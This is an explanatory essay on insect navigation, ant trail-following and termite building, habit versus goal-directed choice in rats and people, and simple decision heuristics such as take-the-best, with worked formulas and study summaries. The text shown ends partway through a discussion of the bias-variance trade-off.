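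A flying bee judges distance by how much scenery passes her eyes, while a desert ant relies on her steps. Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf demonstrated the ant's method in 2006 with ants that had walked ten metres to some food. They lengthened some ants' legs with pig-bristle stilts and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts ran about fifteen metres before they began to look for the nest, and the ants with shortened legs ran about six. Ants that later made the whole round trip on their altered legs judged the distance correctly.

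The ants get their direction from the sky, mainly from the pattern of polarised light. With a distance and a direction for every stretch, an ant can keep a running total of where she is relative to the nest, a process that biologists call path integration. If x is her distance east of the nest and y her distance north, then each time she walks a short distance d at an angle θ clockwise from north, the update is

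x ← x + d sin θ
y ← y + d cos θ.

An ant that walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north has a running total of (30, 40). Home is then 30 metres west and 40 metres south, which is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres in a straight line, about 37 degrees west of south. She needs to remember only the current total, not the route, because the total would be the same if she had wandered 500 metres instead of 70 to reach the same spot.

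Suppose someone picks her up at the food and puts her down 20 metres further east. She hasn't walked, so her total is still (30, 40), though she is now at (50, 40). She runs 50 metres in the old direction and stops at (20, 0), 20 metres east of her nest. Her error exactly matches the distance and direction she was carried, however long her journey was. Real desert ants do this on open ground without landmarks, then search in widening loops around the place where the nest should be. They need to search even when nobody has moved them, because an error of five degrees over 50 metres puts an ant more than four metres from a hole she can barely see.

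The ant's calculation is less exact than the sums above. In 1988, Martin Müller and Wehner sent ants round sharp bends and found that the ants set off for home with small errors, always towards the same side. They concluded that ants use a simpler calculation that approximates the vector sum. On ordinary trips, left and right turns tend to cancel out, so the approximation causes little error.

### A toolkit or a map

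Biologists have argued for decades over whether insects also have a cognitive map, a single memory of how places lie in relation to one another that lets an animal work out a route it has never travelled. Wehner's alternative is a toolkit of separate routines. An ant follows her home vector. Where she recognises the scenery, she moves to make her current view match a remembered one. If both fail, she searches. Each routine has its own trigger, and the routines don't need to share information in a common format.

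The argument is relevant to deliberation because an animal with a map could compare several routes before setting off. Having a map wouldn't prove that it did, but an animal with only the toolkit would have much less to compare.

Wehner's best evidence comes from ants that take one route out and another back. In 2006 he and his colleagues caught Australian desert ants on their way home and put them on their own outward route. The ants behaved as if they were lost, although they had walked that route many times. An ant with a mental map of the area would have recognised the spot and turned for home, but these ants seemed to have linked the views along the route only with going out.

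Randolf Menzel wrote a review with Wehner in 1990 that found no good evidence for maps in insects, but he later came to think that honeybees have them. In 2005 his group caught bees as they left a feeder, released them elsewhere and followed them by radar. The bees first flew the direction and distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. They then searched for a while before flying straight to the hive from places where no stored vector could have directed them. Some went to the feeder first and home from there. In 2014 the group anaesthetised bees for several hours, which set back their internal clocks and made them misread the sun. These bees started off in the wrong direction but got home about as well as bees that had not been anaesthetised.

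Allen Cheung and others replied in the same year that the bees could have used the skyline to correct their course. A view changes gradually with distance, so a bee that has flown around the hive in every direction can often start from a place she has never visited and move so that what she sees better matches what she remembers. James Gould had reported in 1986 that displaced bees took new short cuts, but when Fred Dyer repeated the test in 1991 and released bees in a quarry, where they couldn't see the landmarks they knew, they failed to take the short cut.

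In 2011, Holk Cruse and Wehner simulated an insect that stored a vector for each food site and had no map. It still produced some of the short cuts that people had treated as signs of a map. An insect that remembers the vectors from the nest to sites A and B can subtract the first from the second to get the direct route from A to B. For example, an ant 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the nest that remembers food 30 metres due east of the nest needs to go 40 metres south, even if she has never walked that route.

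A returning honeybee indicates the direction and distance of food with a movement called the waggle dance. In 2023 Menzel's group caught bees that had followed a dance but had not yet been to the food, and released them somewhere else. The bees flew the vector from the dance and then tended to search towards the food's real location, which is hard to explain with the vector alone. This suggests that they could relate the dance to ground they already knew. The toolkit explains nearly everything that researchers have seen in desert ants, but whether it is enough for honeybees is still open, because an experimenter can never be sure that a bee released in a familiar region sees nothing she can use.

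### How a colony chooses a branch

Many ants avoid the problem of finding the way by marking it. An Argentine ant lays a chemical trail, or pheromone, as she walks and tends to follow trails that others have laid. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues gave colonies a bridge with two branches between the nest and the food, and in 1990 described the choice at the fork with one formula. If L ants have already taken the left branch and R the right, the next ant goes left with probability

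P(left) = (k + L)ⁿ / ((k + L)ⁿ + (k + R)ⁿ).

The number k measures how much traffic it takes before the trail affects the ants' choices, and n measures how sharply they respond to a difference in traffic between the branches. Values of about k = 20 and n = 2 fitted the experiments. When 7 ants have gone left and 3 right, the next goes left with probability 27² / (27² + 23²), or 0.58. When 60 have gone left and 20 right, the probability is 80² / (80² + 40²), or 0.80.

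In the first case 70% of the ants have gone left, but the next ant has only a 58% chance of doing so, which tends to even out the branches. In the second case 75% have gone left and the next ant has an 80% chance of doing the same, so the lead grows. The change comes when a total of 2k / (n − 1) ants have chosen a branch, which is 40 with these values. Before then, chance differences tend to shrink. Afterwards an even split is unstable, and one branch will take most of the traffic even if the two are identical, as happened in the experiments. With n = 1 the change never comes, and the colony would never settle on one branch.

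When one branch is twice as long as the other, colonies usually choose the short one, although no ant measures either. Suppose twenty ants set out together and split evenly, and the short branch takes one minute and the long branch two. After a minute, the ten ants on the short branch reach the food. When they turn back, they find the trail of ten ants on the short branch and none on the long one, because the others haven't arrived. Each takes the short branch with probability 30² / (30² + 20²), or 0.69, so about seven do, and they reach the nest two minutes after setting out. The nest end of the short branch then has seventeen marks and that of the long branch ten, so the next ant to leave takes the short branch with probability 0.60. Further traffic amplifies the difference in scent.

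The same amplification can keep a colony on the longer route. In an experiment that Simon Goss and colleagues published in 1989, the ants had only the long branch for the first half hour. When the researchers added the short one, the colony mostly went on using the long one. If 200 ants have marked the long branch and none the short, the formula gives the next ant a chance of 20² / (20² + 220²), or less than 1%, of trying the short branch. Habit kept the London commuters on their old routes in the same way before the strike, but the ants' habit is stored in the marks on the ground. Black garden ants switch more easily because they have a further rule: an ant that finds herself heading well away from her goal often turns round. Ralph Beckers and colleagues found in 1992 that this lets their colonies switch to a short branch that opens late.

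An ant at the fork responds to the pheromone on both sides at once. Andrea Perna and colleagues tracked Argentine ants in 2012 and found that they turn towards the side with more pheromone, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two sides divided by the total. Steering this way requires two antennae but no representation of the branches or where they lead, even though it could look like a simple form of deliberation. The length of each journey influences the ants' choice only through its effect on traffic.

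Army ants can trap themselves in a circle by following their own trail. They are nearly blind, and follow the trail and one another closely. If a group loses contact with the main column and its leading ants come upon the track of those behind, the group closes into a ring. Each ant then follows a fresh trail and adds to it, so every lap makes leaving less likely. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a ring 1,200 feet around that took each ant two and a half hours to complete. Many of the ants in a ring walk until they die, though Theodore Schneirla, who watched one form on a flat surface in Panama, thought that roots and fallen leaves normally break a ring up before it becomes fatal. As with the digger wasp's repeated visits, each step makes sense in the ant's immediate surroundings.

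### Building on what is already there

An ant's trail affects only where other ants walk, but when insects build, the trace that guides the next worker is also part of the structure. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé watched termites repair their nests and in 1959 proposed that the structure built so far guides what termites do next. When a termite drops a pellet of soil, the next termite becomes more likely to drop one in the same place, and the heap grows into a pillar. Grassé called this stigmergy, from the Greek words for "goad" and "work".

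Chance differences would be enough to start the process on bare ground. If termites drop pellets at random but favour places that already have some, a spot that gets three early on by chance will attract more than its neighbours, much as one branch of the bridge does. Several pillars rise some distance apart because each uses pellets that might otherwise have been dropped nearby.

Grassé's account does not specify which feature of a heap prompts a termite to add the next pellet. For years the leading candidate was a pheromone that termites mix into the soil. In 2016, Anaïs Khuong and colleagues found good evidence for such a pheromone in black garden ants. Those ants also use their own bodies to gauge height, and start to widen a pillar into a roof at roughly the height an ant can reach. For termites the evidence was contradictory, since some experiments pointed to a chemical and others to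 the shape of the surface.

In 2024, Giulio Facchini and colleagues tested how termites choose where to build, using small arenas of damp clay with added features such as pillars and a wall. The termites picked up pellets wherever they happened to be, but dropped them mainly at the tips of the pillars, along the top edges of the wall, and at the border between the clay and the surrounding material. The tips and edges are sharply curved, but the border is flat, so curvature can't be the whole cue. Water evaporates faster from all these places than from their surroundings. The researchers also showed by calculation and experiment that evaporation from a damp surface increases with its curvature. A termite that drops her pellet where water evaporates fastest will therefore put it on the tip of a pillar, which makes the pillar taller and leaves a new tip for the next termite. The researchers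 identified evaporation by elimination and didn't change the moisture while keeping the shape the same, which would be a stronger test.

Solitary insects can build in this way too, with each stage of the work prompting the next. An Australian mud wasp builds a curved funnel over the entrance to her burrow, starting with a straight stem at the edge of the hole. Andrew Smith reported in 1978 that when he made a new hole in the stem of a finished funnel, the wasp built a second complete funnel on top of the first. A hole in mud normally triggers building, and she has no rule for checking whether a funnel is already there.

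### What the surroundings contribute

Bees can also learn whether one shape is above or below another, and they may do this without understanding spatial relations. Vasas and Chittka cite a study of bees' flight paths which suggested that they inspect only the bottom of each pattern. If the familiar reference shape is there, the other shape must be above it, so the bee has to identify only one shape.

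In all four skills described here, insects rely on their movements or surroundings for part of the computation. The bee's flight turns shapes spread over a card into successive pulses, which a leaky counter can add up. The ant's legs supply the distances for her running total. The colony stores the results of earlier journeys on the ground, where they serve the same purpose as carried digits in long multiplication. For termites, the unfinished building is itself the record of what has been built so far. Engineers have built robots on the same principle.

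Experimenters can easily make these behaviours fail because part of the computation lies outside the insect's brain. Lifting an ant, opening a branch late or making a hole in a funnel alters that part, and the insect usually has no second record to check it against. A person doing long multiplication would be in much the same position if someone changed a digit on the page while she looked away.

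Counting neurons or rules underestimates what the animal needs. The four-neuron counter works only in a bee that can already stay a steady two centimetres from a card, find the next shape and avoid the ones she has seen.

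## What learned habits can do, and how they are told from planning

Evolution can't have given rats a rule about levers, yet a hungry rat in a box with a lever soon learns to press it if pressing brings food. Past rewards may simply have strengthened the response, or the rat may press because it expects food and wants it. An experimenter who only watches the rat can't tell which explanation is right, just as the onlooker couldn't tell why Anna and Beth turned left.

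### Two ways of valuing an action

Researchers write these two explanations as two computations. In the first, the animal stores a number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, and Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking that action in that situation. The reward that follows is r, which is 0 if there is none. The animal is then in a new situation s′, whose stored value is V(s′). The bracket is the difference between the result and the value predicted by Q(s, a), and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the animal corrects at once. Computer scientists call this a temporal-difference update because it compares estimates from successive moments.

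In the second computation, the animal stores a model of what its actions lead to and works out their values when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′).

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′, U(s′) is how much the animal wants s′ at that moment, and Σ means adding up over every situation that might follow. An animal is deliberating when it calculates this sum for each action and compares the results. Researchers call this model-based choice, and they call choice by stored values model-free.

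Suppose that pressing the lever has always produced food, and that food is worth 1. Both computations give the press a value of 1. If the food then becomes worthless, the planner's U(food) and her value for pressing both drop to 0 before she touches the lever again. The stored value stays at 1 until she presses and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press removes a tenth of what is left, so the value is 0.90 after one press, 0.81 after two, and just under half, at 0.48, after seven.

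### Making the food unwanted

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this difference at the start of the 1980s in an experiment that became the standard form of outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take the rats away from the lever and make the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by giving them the pellets along with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever and count the presses without delivering any food.

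Experimenters withhold the food during the test because otherwise a rat with only stored values would press, get a pellet she now dislikes and press less, and after a few presses she would look like a planner. But unrewarded presses also lower stored values, so all the rats will slow down during the test. Experimenters therefore need a comparison group for which the food is still good. Stored values fall equally in both groups, so only a rat that connects the lever with the food, and the food with feeling sick, has a reason to press less from the start.

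Adams found in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed the lever less once they no longer wanted the pellets, so they were using knowledge of what the lever produced. Rats that had earned about 500 pressed as much as the comparison group, so their pressing had become a habit.

Even the moderately trained rats didn't stop pressing altogether. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Dickinson's later comment that some pressing seemed "impervious to outcome devaluation". He and Adams suspected it was habitual. Habit and planning may therefore both influence the same action, which fits the commuters who deliberate a little before making their usual choice.

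*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* offers an explanation for why an animal that can plan might stop doing so. It simulates Adams's experiment with an agent for which planning is accurate but slow. Early in training, the agent's stored values are unreliable, so planning is worth the delay. After long training, planning would nearly always lead to the same press as the stored values, so the agent skips it to save time. As a result, it keeps pressing when the food becomes poisonous.

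The shift with training is less regular than this explanation suggests. Even after at least 100 sessions, the rats working for alcohol in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed less when the experimenters had let them drink beforehand. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box to start each trial. Rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session of this training but quickly lost the sensitivity, presumably because the lever's arrival was a strong cue. The result in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* is the hardest to reconcile with the explanation, because rats showed a devaluation effect after sixteen sessions but not after two or eight. Rats that ignore devaluation after two sessions can hardly have an overlearned habit, and they may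 not yet have learned exactly what the lever produces.

### Chains learned from the end backwards

In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) argue that learning by association can produce more complex behaviour than many biologists and psychologists have thought. They attribute the underestimate to most mathematical models of animal learning leaving out conditioned reinforcement, the process by which something that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. For example, a dog that often hears a click before food will eventually work just to hear the click.

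In their model, situations have stored values as well as actions. After each step, the animal updates the value of the situation it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)].

Take a squirrel that has to turn a nut, bite it and prie it open to reach a kernel worth 1. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that everything starts at 0, that effort costs nothing and that the learning rate is 0.5. After each successful attempt, the values are:

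| Successful attempts | Whole nut | Turned nut | Cracked nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The first success raises the value of only the cracked nut, since that is what the squirrel had just before the kernel. On the second, biting a turned nut leads to a cracked nut, which is now worth 0.50, so the turned nut gains half of that. On the third, the whole nut gains value too. The value she gives the correct action at each stage grows in the same way. She learns to turn a nut because a turned nut has become worth having, without needing to represent the kernel two steps ahead.

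To choose between actions, the simulated animal takes action a with probability

e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b, and β sets how closely choices follow the values. If biting is worth 0.5 and the only alternative is worth 0, the animal bites 62% of the time when β is 1 and 92% when β is 5. The formula compares numbers, which might seem to make it a form of deliberation. But each number is only the strength of a response and carries no information about where the response leads, so this is closer to Minsky's matching rules, of which the highest-ranked one wins.

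Given enough experience, this kind of learning comes close to the best possible behaviour in many tasks, provided that the animal can tell its situations apart. But getting started can take many attempts. If an animal must find a sequence of l actions by chance, with m possible actions at each step, and must return to the beginning after every mistake, it needs at least about mˡ attempts. With ten possible actions and four steps, that is 10,000. Animal trainers avoid this by teaching the last step first, then the last two, and so on. The number of attempts then grows only in proportion to l × m, which is 40 in this example if one success is enough to learn a step.

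A similar shortcut sometimes occurs in nature. Young chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea don't learn to crack nuts with stones until they are three and a half to five years old. They have to pick up a nut, place it on a stone, pick up another stone, strike and eat. Observers saw beginners do about forty different things with nuts and stones, so there are about 100 million possible five-step sequences. Enquist and colleagues simulated a learner that had two advantages. It got an already open nut on 1% of attempts, as young chimpanzees do by stealing from their mothers, and three-quarters of its mistakes had no consequence beyond a wasted attempt. In a typical run it became proficient after about 1,500 attempts, or four years at one a day. Success seemed to arrive suddenly, over about a hundred attempts, although the values had been rising for a long time.

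The simulation leaves out the skill of hitting a nut, and the researchers chose the probabilities of theft and harmless mistakes. Better evidence comes from black rats that strip pine cones for the seeds. Ran Aisner and Joseph Terkel found that the rats couldn't learn this in three months unless they were given partly opened cones. Pups raised by skilled mothers, including foster mothers, all learned the whole sequence. They began by taking seeds and half-stripped cones from them, which is the order in which a chain should form.

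### Where chains go wrong

Patricia Cronin reported in 1980 how stored values can lead an animal to the wrong choice. Her pigeons could peck a red light or a green one. Pecking red produced a yellow light, then a blue light, then food. Pecking green produced blue, then yellow, then nothing. The delay between peck and result was about a minute, longer than pigeons can easily remember a colour. The birds chose green, the unrewarded option, about 90% of the time.

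Conditioned reinforcement explains the mistake. Blue is the last thing a pigeon sees before food, so blue gains value. Pecking green brings blue at once, so the pigeon learns to peck green. In a simpler version, where red always led to yellow and green always led to blue, pigeons pecked red about 95% of the time. The same learning rule therefore produces nearly perfect or nearly the worst possible behaviour, depending on whether each light identifies the situation.

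Inborn tendencies can also disrupt a learned chain of actions. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows, taught a raccoon to put a token into a box in exchange for food. It learned quickly but later began to hold on to the token, which an animal planning ahead for the food would not have done. In Enquist and colleagues' model, the token gains value because it precedes food, and raccoons have an inborn tendency to hold on to valuable things. When the researchers gave "keep" a higher β than the other actions, the simulated raccoon learned the task and then got worse at it, as the real one had.

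### Apes and ravens that save tools

If chains can reach this far, they might also explain behaviour that looks like planning for tomorrow. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans would take a suitable tool and bring it back an hour later, or the next morning, to get food from a device. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar behaviour in ravens. The birds first learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a token to a person for food. Later, with no box in sight, they usually picked the right object from among others on a tray, even when they had to wait seventeen hours to use it.

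In 2018, Johan Lind simulated both experiments with the chaining model. Only the tool had repeatedly preceded food during training, so the simulated animal already valued the tool itself when the tray appeared, and took it for that reason. The length of the wait made little difference, since the animal only had to have the tool when the box came back and then use it as it had learned to. Lind's results followed the main patterns in the real animals' choices, and he concluded that learning by association could not be ruled out as a complete explanation.

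Before the simulation appeared, Kabadayi and Osvath had argued that the ravens were planning. Wild ravens neither use tools nor barter, so a special instinct for hiding food could not have prepared them for these tasks. Sceptics had suggested that such an instinct might explain any apparent foresight, since ravens hide food in the wild. The birds also passed up a small piece of food for a tool that would earn them a better one, and took account of how long they would have to wait for it.

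These are good arguments against an instinct but weaker ones against a learned chain, because training can give value to a stone or a bottle cap as easily as to natural food. Self-control doesn't rule out a learned chain either. Enquist and colleagues simulated an animal that could take a reward of 1 immediately or wait for a reward of 5, and it learned to wait once the situation after waiting had gained value. To explain the ravens' response to delay, the model would also need separate values for a tool that is useful soon and one that is useful later.

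More examples of animals saving tools can't settle the matter for either side. A better test would offer a raven two tools that had brought it food equally often, only one of which fits the box it will be given next. If the raven chose correctly the first time it faced that choice, equal stored values couldn't explain its success.

### The two-step task

Psychologists who study people usually want hundreds of choices from each person, but a reward can be made unwanted only once or twice. Many of them therefore use the two-step task, which separates the two computations within a single run of choices. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, analyse the task using a simplified version. The player chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to room a 80% of the time and to room b otherwise, and choosing B does the reverse. One room pays out 80% of the time and the other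 20%, and the rooms swap these odds every fifty rounds.

Habit and planning lead to different choices after an unusual round. Suppose a player chooses A, which usually leads to room a, but lands in room b and wins. A simple stored-value learner credits A with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner reasons that room b is paying out and that B is the usual way to get there. If she now thinks that room a pays 0.2 and room b 0.8, then A is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and B is worth 0.68, so she switches. A player who repeats a choice after an ordinary win but switches after a win by the unusual route therefore looks like a planner.

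In the original version of the task, where the unusual route comes up 30% of the time and the payouts drift slowly, planning gives hardly any advantage. Akam and colleagues found that a simulated planner won on 55.7% of rounds and a simple stored-value learner on 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds that planning does not improve accuracy there. In the simplified version, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the stored-value learner 59.4%. People who already know the rules may plan even when it gives no advantage, but animals need an incentive to plan.

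A clearer reward for planning also makes it easier to imitate. Akam and colleagues built a player that treats the result of the last round as its present situation, and ends up with four rules:

- After a win in room a, choose A.
- After a win in room b, choose B.
- After a loss in room a, choose B.
- After a loss in room b, choose A.

A player that follows this small rule table passes the usual test for planning. After choosing A and winning in room b, it switches to B, as the planner does, but without predicting where B leads. The rules work because the room that gave a reward last time is probably still giving one, and they need no revision when the rooms swap. With its settings tuned for reward, this player won more often than the simple stored-value learners.

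An experimenter can still detect the four-rule imitator by looking at earlier rounds, because only the last round affects its choice. A second imitator avoids this weakness by keeping a running estimate of which room is the good one. It chooses A if the good room is probably a, and B if it is probably b. If it starts at 0.50 for each room and wins in b, the probability that b is the good room rises to 0.80. Allowing for a 2% chance that the rooms swap between rounds, a second win in b raises it to about 0.94. A loss in b then lowers it to about 0.74, so the imitator still chooses B, whereas under the four rules it would have chosen A.

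This player did about as well as the planner, and its choices depended on past rounds in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting mathematical models of both to the choices, and they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds each, while a person in the original experiments played about 200. They think the people were probably planning, since the people had been told how the task worked and had little time to discover the pattern. Animals that practise for months have more time to discover it, so this reasoning does not extend to them.

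The second imitator does so well because it infers which room is currently giving rewards, which it can't see directly, and has a habit attached to the answer. Akam and colleagues compare it to someone who has stopped planning the journey to work and just takes one route in the rush hour and another outside it. Whether this counts as a model of the world is partly a matter of definition, and they suggest that stored-value and model-based choice are better seen as ends of a spectrum. But the imitator never represents what A or B would lead to, so one way to expose it is to change which choice usually leads to which room. A planner that keeps learning where each choice leads can adjust, while the imitator's fixed link between "room b is good" and "choose B" no longer holds.

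### The trouble with making habits in people

Overtraining produces habits in rats and should do the same in people, but for most of the past decade laboratory experiments have failed to show this. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people in a brain scanner to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat their fill of one. People pressed less for that snack after one day of training, but kept pressing for it after three. De Wit and colleagues tried to get a similar effect in five experiments and failed every time. In one, students practised pressing pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 trials for each warning signal, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes. In another, which repeated Tricomi's design, the one-day group made about 2,100 presses on average and the three-day group about 11,400. Both groups cut their pressing for the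 unwanted snack, and the longer training made no detectable difference.

Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which everyday habits took 66 days to form on average, and the cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn had been eating popcorn at the cinema for years. The laboratory tasks also differ from the rats' task. People usually choose between two responses, and rats given a choice of two during training remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Alternatively, people may form the habit but override it, because they are free to think in a quiet laboratory.

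Later attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of longer training, but most participants in both groups barely adjusted to devaluation. Two teams took this to mean that the task creates habits within a single day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, which they could take home rather than eat on the spot, or thought they should keep earning it. The researchers replaced the food with money, so that one of the two outcomes turned into a loss. Among 107 students, training for three days instead of one again made no difference, but this time most people adjusted. Failure to adjust was more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions or for whom the devaluation had otherwise worked less well. The researchers found the same connection when they reanalysed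 the two earlier datasets, though they had not planned that analysis in advance.

Continuing to press is therefore evidence of habit only if the person has stopped wanting the snack, and the group's average rating of the snack can't show that for each member. In another standard test, contingency degradation, experimenters change the rules so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test failed to detect habits induced in humans (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

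One exception is *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), which describes a game that people could play on their phones, outside the laboratory, whenever they liked. Longer training did make players less sensitive to devaluation. Oddly, the keenest players, who practised and earned the most, were more likely to remain sensitive, so the number of repetitions can't be all that matters.

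### Too little time to think

If people override their habits by thinking, a habit should appear when they have no time to think. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarises a 2019 experiment in which Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials, until they knew the pairs. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols and had everyone learn the new pairs. In the test, people had to respond exactly on the last of a series of tones, and the symbol appeared at varying times before that tone.

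With little time to prepare, the people who had practised for four days often pressed the old key, and did so more than the other group. With more than 600 milliseconds, the groups no longer differed. The habit was evidently still present when people had more time, but a slower process usually corrected it before they pressed a key. Several teams have since replicated the main finding.

Hardwick's test, however, measures whether an old response comes out in place of a new one, and doesn't involve an unwanted reward. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test. Everyone had six sessions of the same training, 1,440 trials in all, and then between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. In one experiment, 29 people had to hold back responses that led to a devalued outcome. In the other, 28 people had to swap two responses. The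 two tests gave different results. Since the training and time limits matched, this is probably because withholding a response and replacing it with another are different tasks. A person might well prepare an old response under pressure and still manage not to make it. Both experiments were small, so the comparison needs repeating with more people.

### Habits without stored value

The stored-value account also has a rival as a description of habit itself. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits grow by repetition alone. In their model, each action in a situation has a strength H, which changes every time the animal acts there:

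H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [x − H(s, a)],

where x is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for all the others. Reward doesn't appear in the formula. It affects habits only indirectly, because animals tend to repeat what has paid off.

The two accounts make opposite predictions about an unrewarded press. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven unrewarded presses reduce a stored value from 1 to 0.48, but they raise a habit strength from 0.50 to 0.76, because each press strengthens the habit whether or not food arrives. On the habit-strength account, a habit reflects past repetition more than an out-of-date estimate of value.

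Some of the human evidence fits this better. If habits were stored values, people who rely heavily on stored values in the two-step task should keep responding for unwanted outcomes. De Wit and colleagues cite several studies that found no such relation, although people who planned more in the two-step task did adjust better to devaluation. In the phone experiment, reliance on stored values was even associated with greater sensitivity to devaluation, though this came from an exploratory analysis. The two-step measure is imperfect, as the imitators show, so these results don't refute the stored-value account, but they do suggest that "model-free" and "habitual" mean different things.

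Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since rats eventually stop pressing a lever that no longer gives a reward. Miller and colleagues attribute this to a separate goal-directed system, which learns about rewards and competes with the habit for control of the next action.

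## Simple rules and trained intuition in human reasoning

Unlike a rat at a lever, which only has to repeat what it has done before, people often have to answer new questions, such as which of two cities is larger. Remembering the answer for one pair of cities doesn't help with another, but a fixed rule can work for new pairs if it specifies how to use what people know about each city. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed such a rule, called take-the-best, which bases each answer on a single fact.

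The facts are cues, meaning features that tend to go with size. The validity of a cue is

v = R / (R + W),

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives across all the pairs in which only one city has the feature. A team in Germany's top football league has a validity of 0.87, because the city with the team is the larger one in 87% of such pairs. The rule has four steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
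2. If you have heard of both, take the cue with the highest validity that you haven't yet checked.
3. If you know that one city has the feature, and don't know that the other has it too, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2. If no cues are left, guess.

In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data, neither Hamburg nor Cologne was the national capital, and both had hosted an exposition, had a team in the top league and were on the Intercity railway line. The fifth cue is whether the city is a state capital. Only Hamburg is, so the rule correctly picks it as the larger city, with 1.65 million people to Cologne's 0.95 million. The next cue would have favoured Cologne, but the rule has already stopped. Someone who counted features would have found five for each city and had to guess. The rule wrongly picks Dortmund over Essen, which was slightly larger, because only Dortmund had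 a team in the league.

The first step, recognition, beats guessing even on its own. When American students recognised only one of two cities, it was the larger one in about 80% of pairs. A student who has heard of half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use recognition for about half the pairs and guess the rest. She will get about 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% right. If she then learns the names of all the others but nothing more, she will have to guess every pair and will get about 50% right.

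Someone who follows these steps is still deliberating, because she compares two options. But she never weighs one reason against another, which many people would have thought essential to a good judgement.

### One reason against nine

The standard statistical method for such questions is multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight, allows for the overlap between cues and adds up the results. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with regression on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities, using simulated people who knew varying amounts about the cities. Take-the-best averaged 65.8% correct and regression 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up about six of a possible twenty pieces of information per question.

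This contest mostly tested how well each method fitted known cases, because the validities and the regression weights both came from the cities in the quiz. A fairer test sets up each method on some of the cases and tries it on the rest. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein did this in 1999 with twenty problems, including house prices, homelessness and school drop-out rates. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted the new ones better on average. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues per question, while regression used 7.7.

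More complex methods have sometimes done better. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, report that a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by up to three percentage points on average across the same twenty problems. The largest comparison, by Şimşek and Buckmann in *Learning From Small Samples*, covered 63 data sets on subjects from ecology to sport. When each method learned from half of the objects and predicted the other half, a form of regression designed for either-or questions scored 74.7% and take-the-best 74.3%. Using only one cue for every question still gave 73.4%. So the rule's early advantage over regression doesn't hold everywhere, but ignoring most of the available information reduces its accuracy very little.

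### When ignoring information helps

A method that ignores information can win because a small sample contains accidents as well as regularities. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a standard formula for the error in a prediction:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and what a method would conclude on average over many samples. Variance is how much its conclusions change from one sample to the next. In one example, researchers fitted curves to the temperatures of 30 days in London and used them to predict the rest of the year. More flexible curves followed the 30 days more closely, but beyond a moderate degree of flexibility they predicted worse. Regression has a similar weakness because it must estimate a weight for every cue, while take-the-best only has to get the order of the cues roughly right. A method that uses every cue can partly avoid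 this weakness if it starts with a strong assumption about the weights and lets the data shift them only a little.

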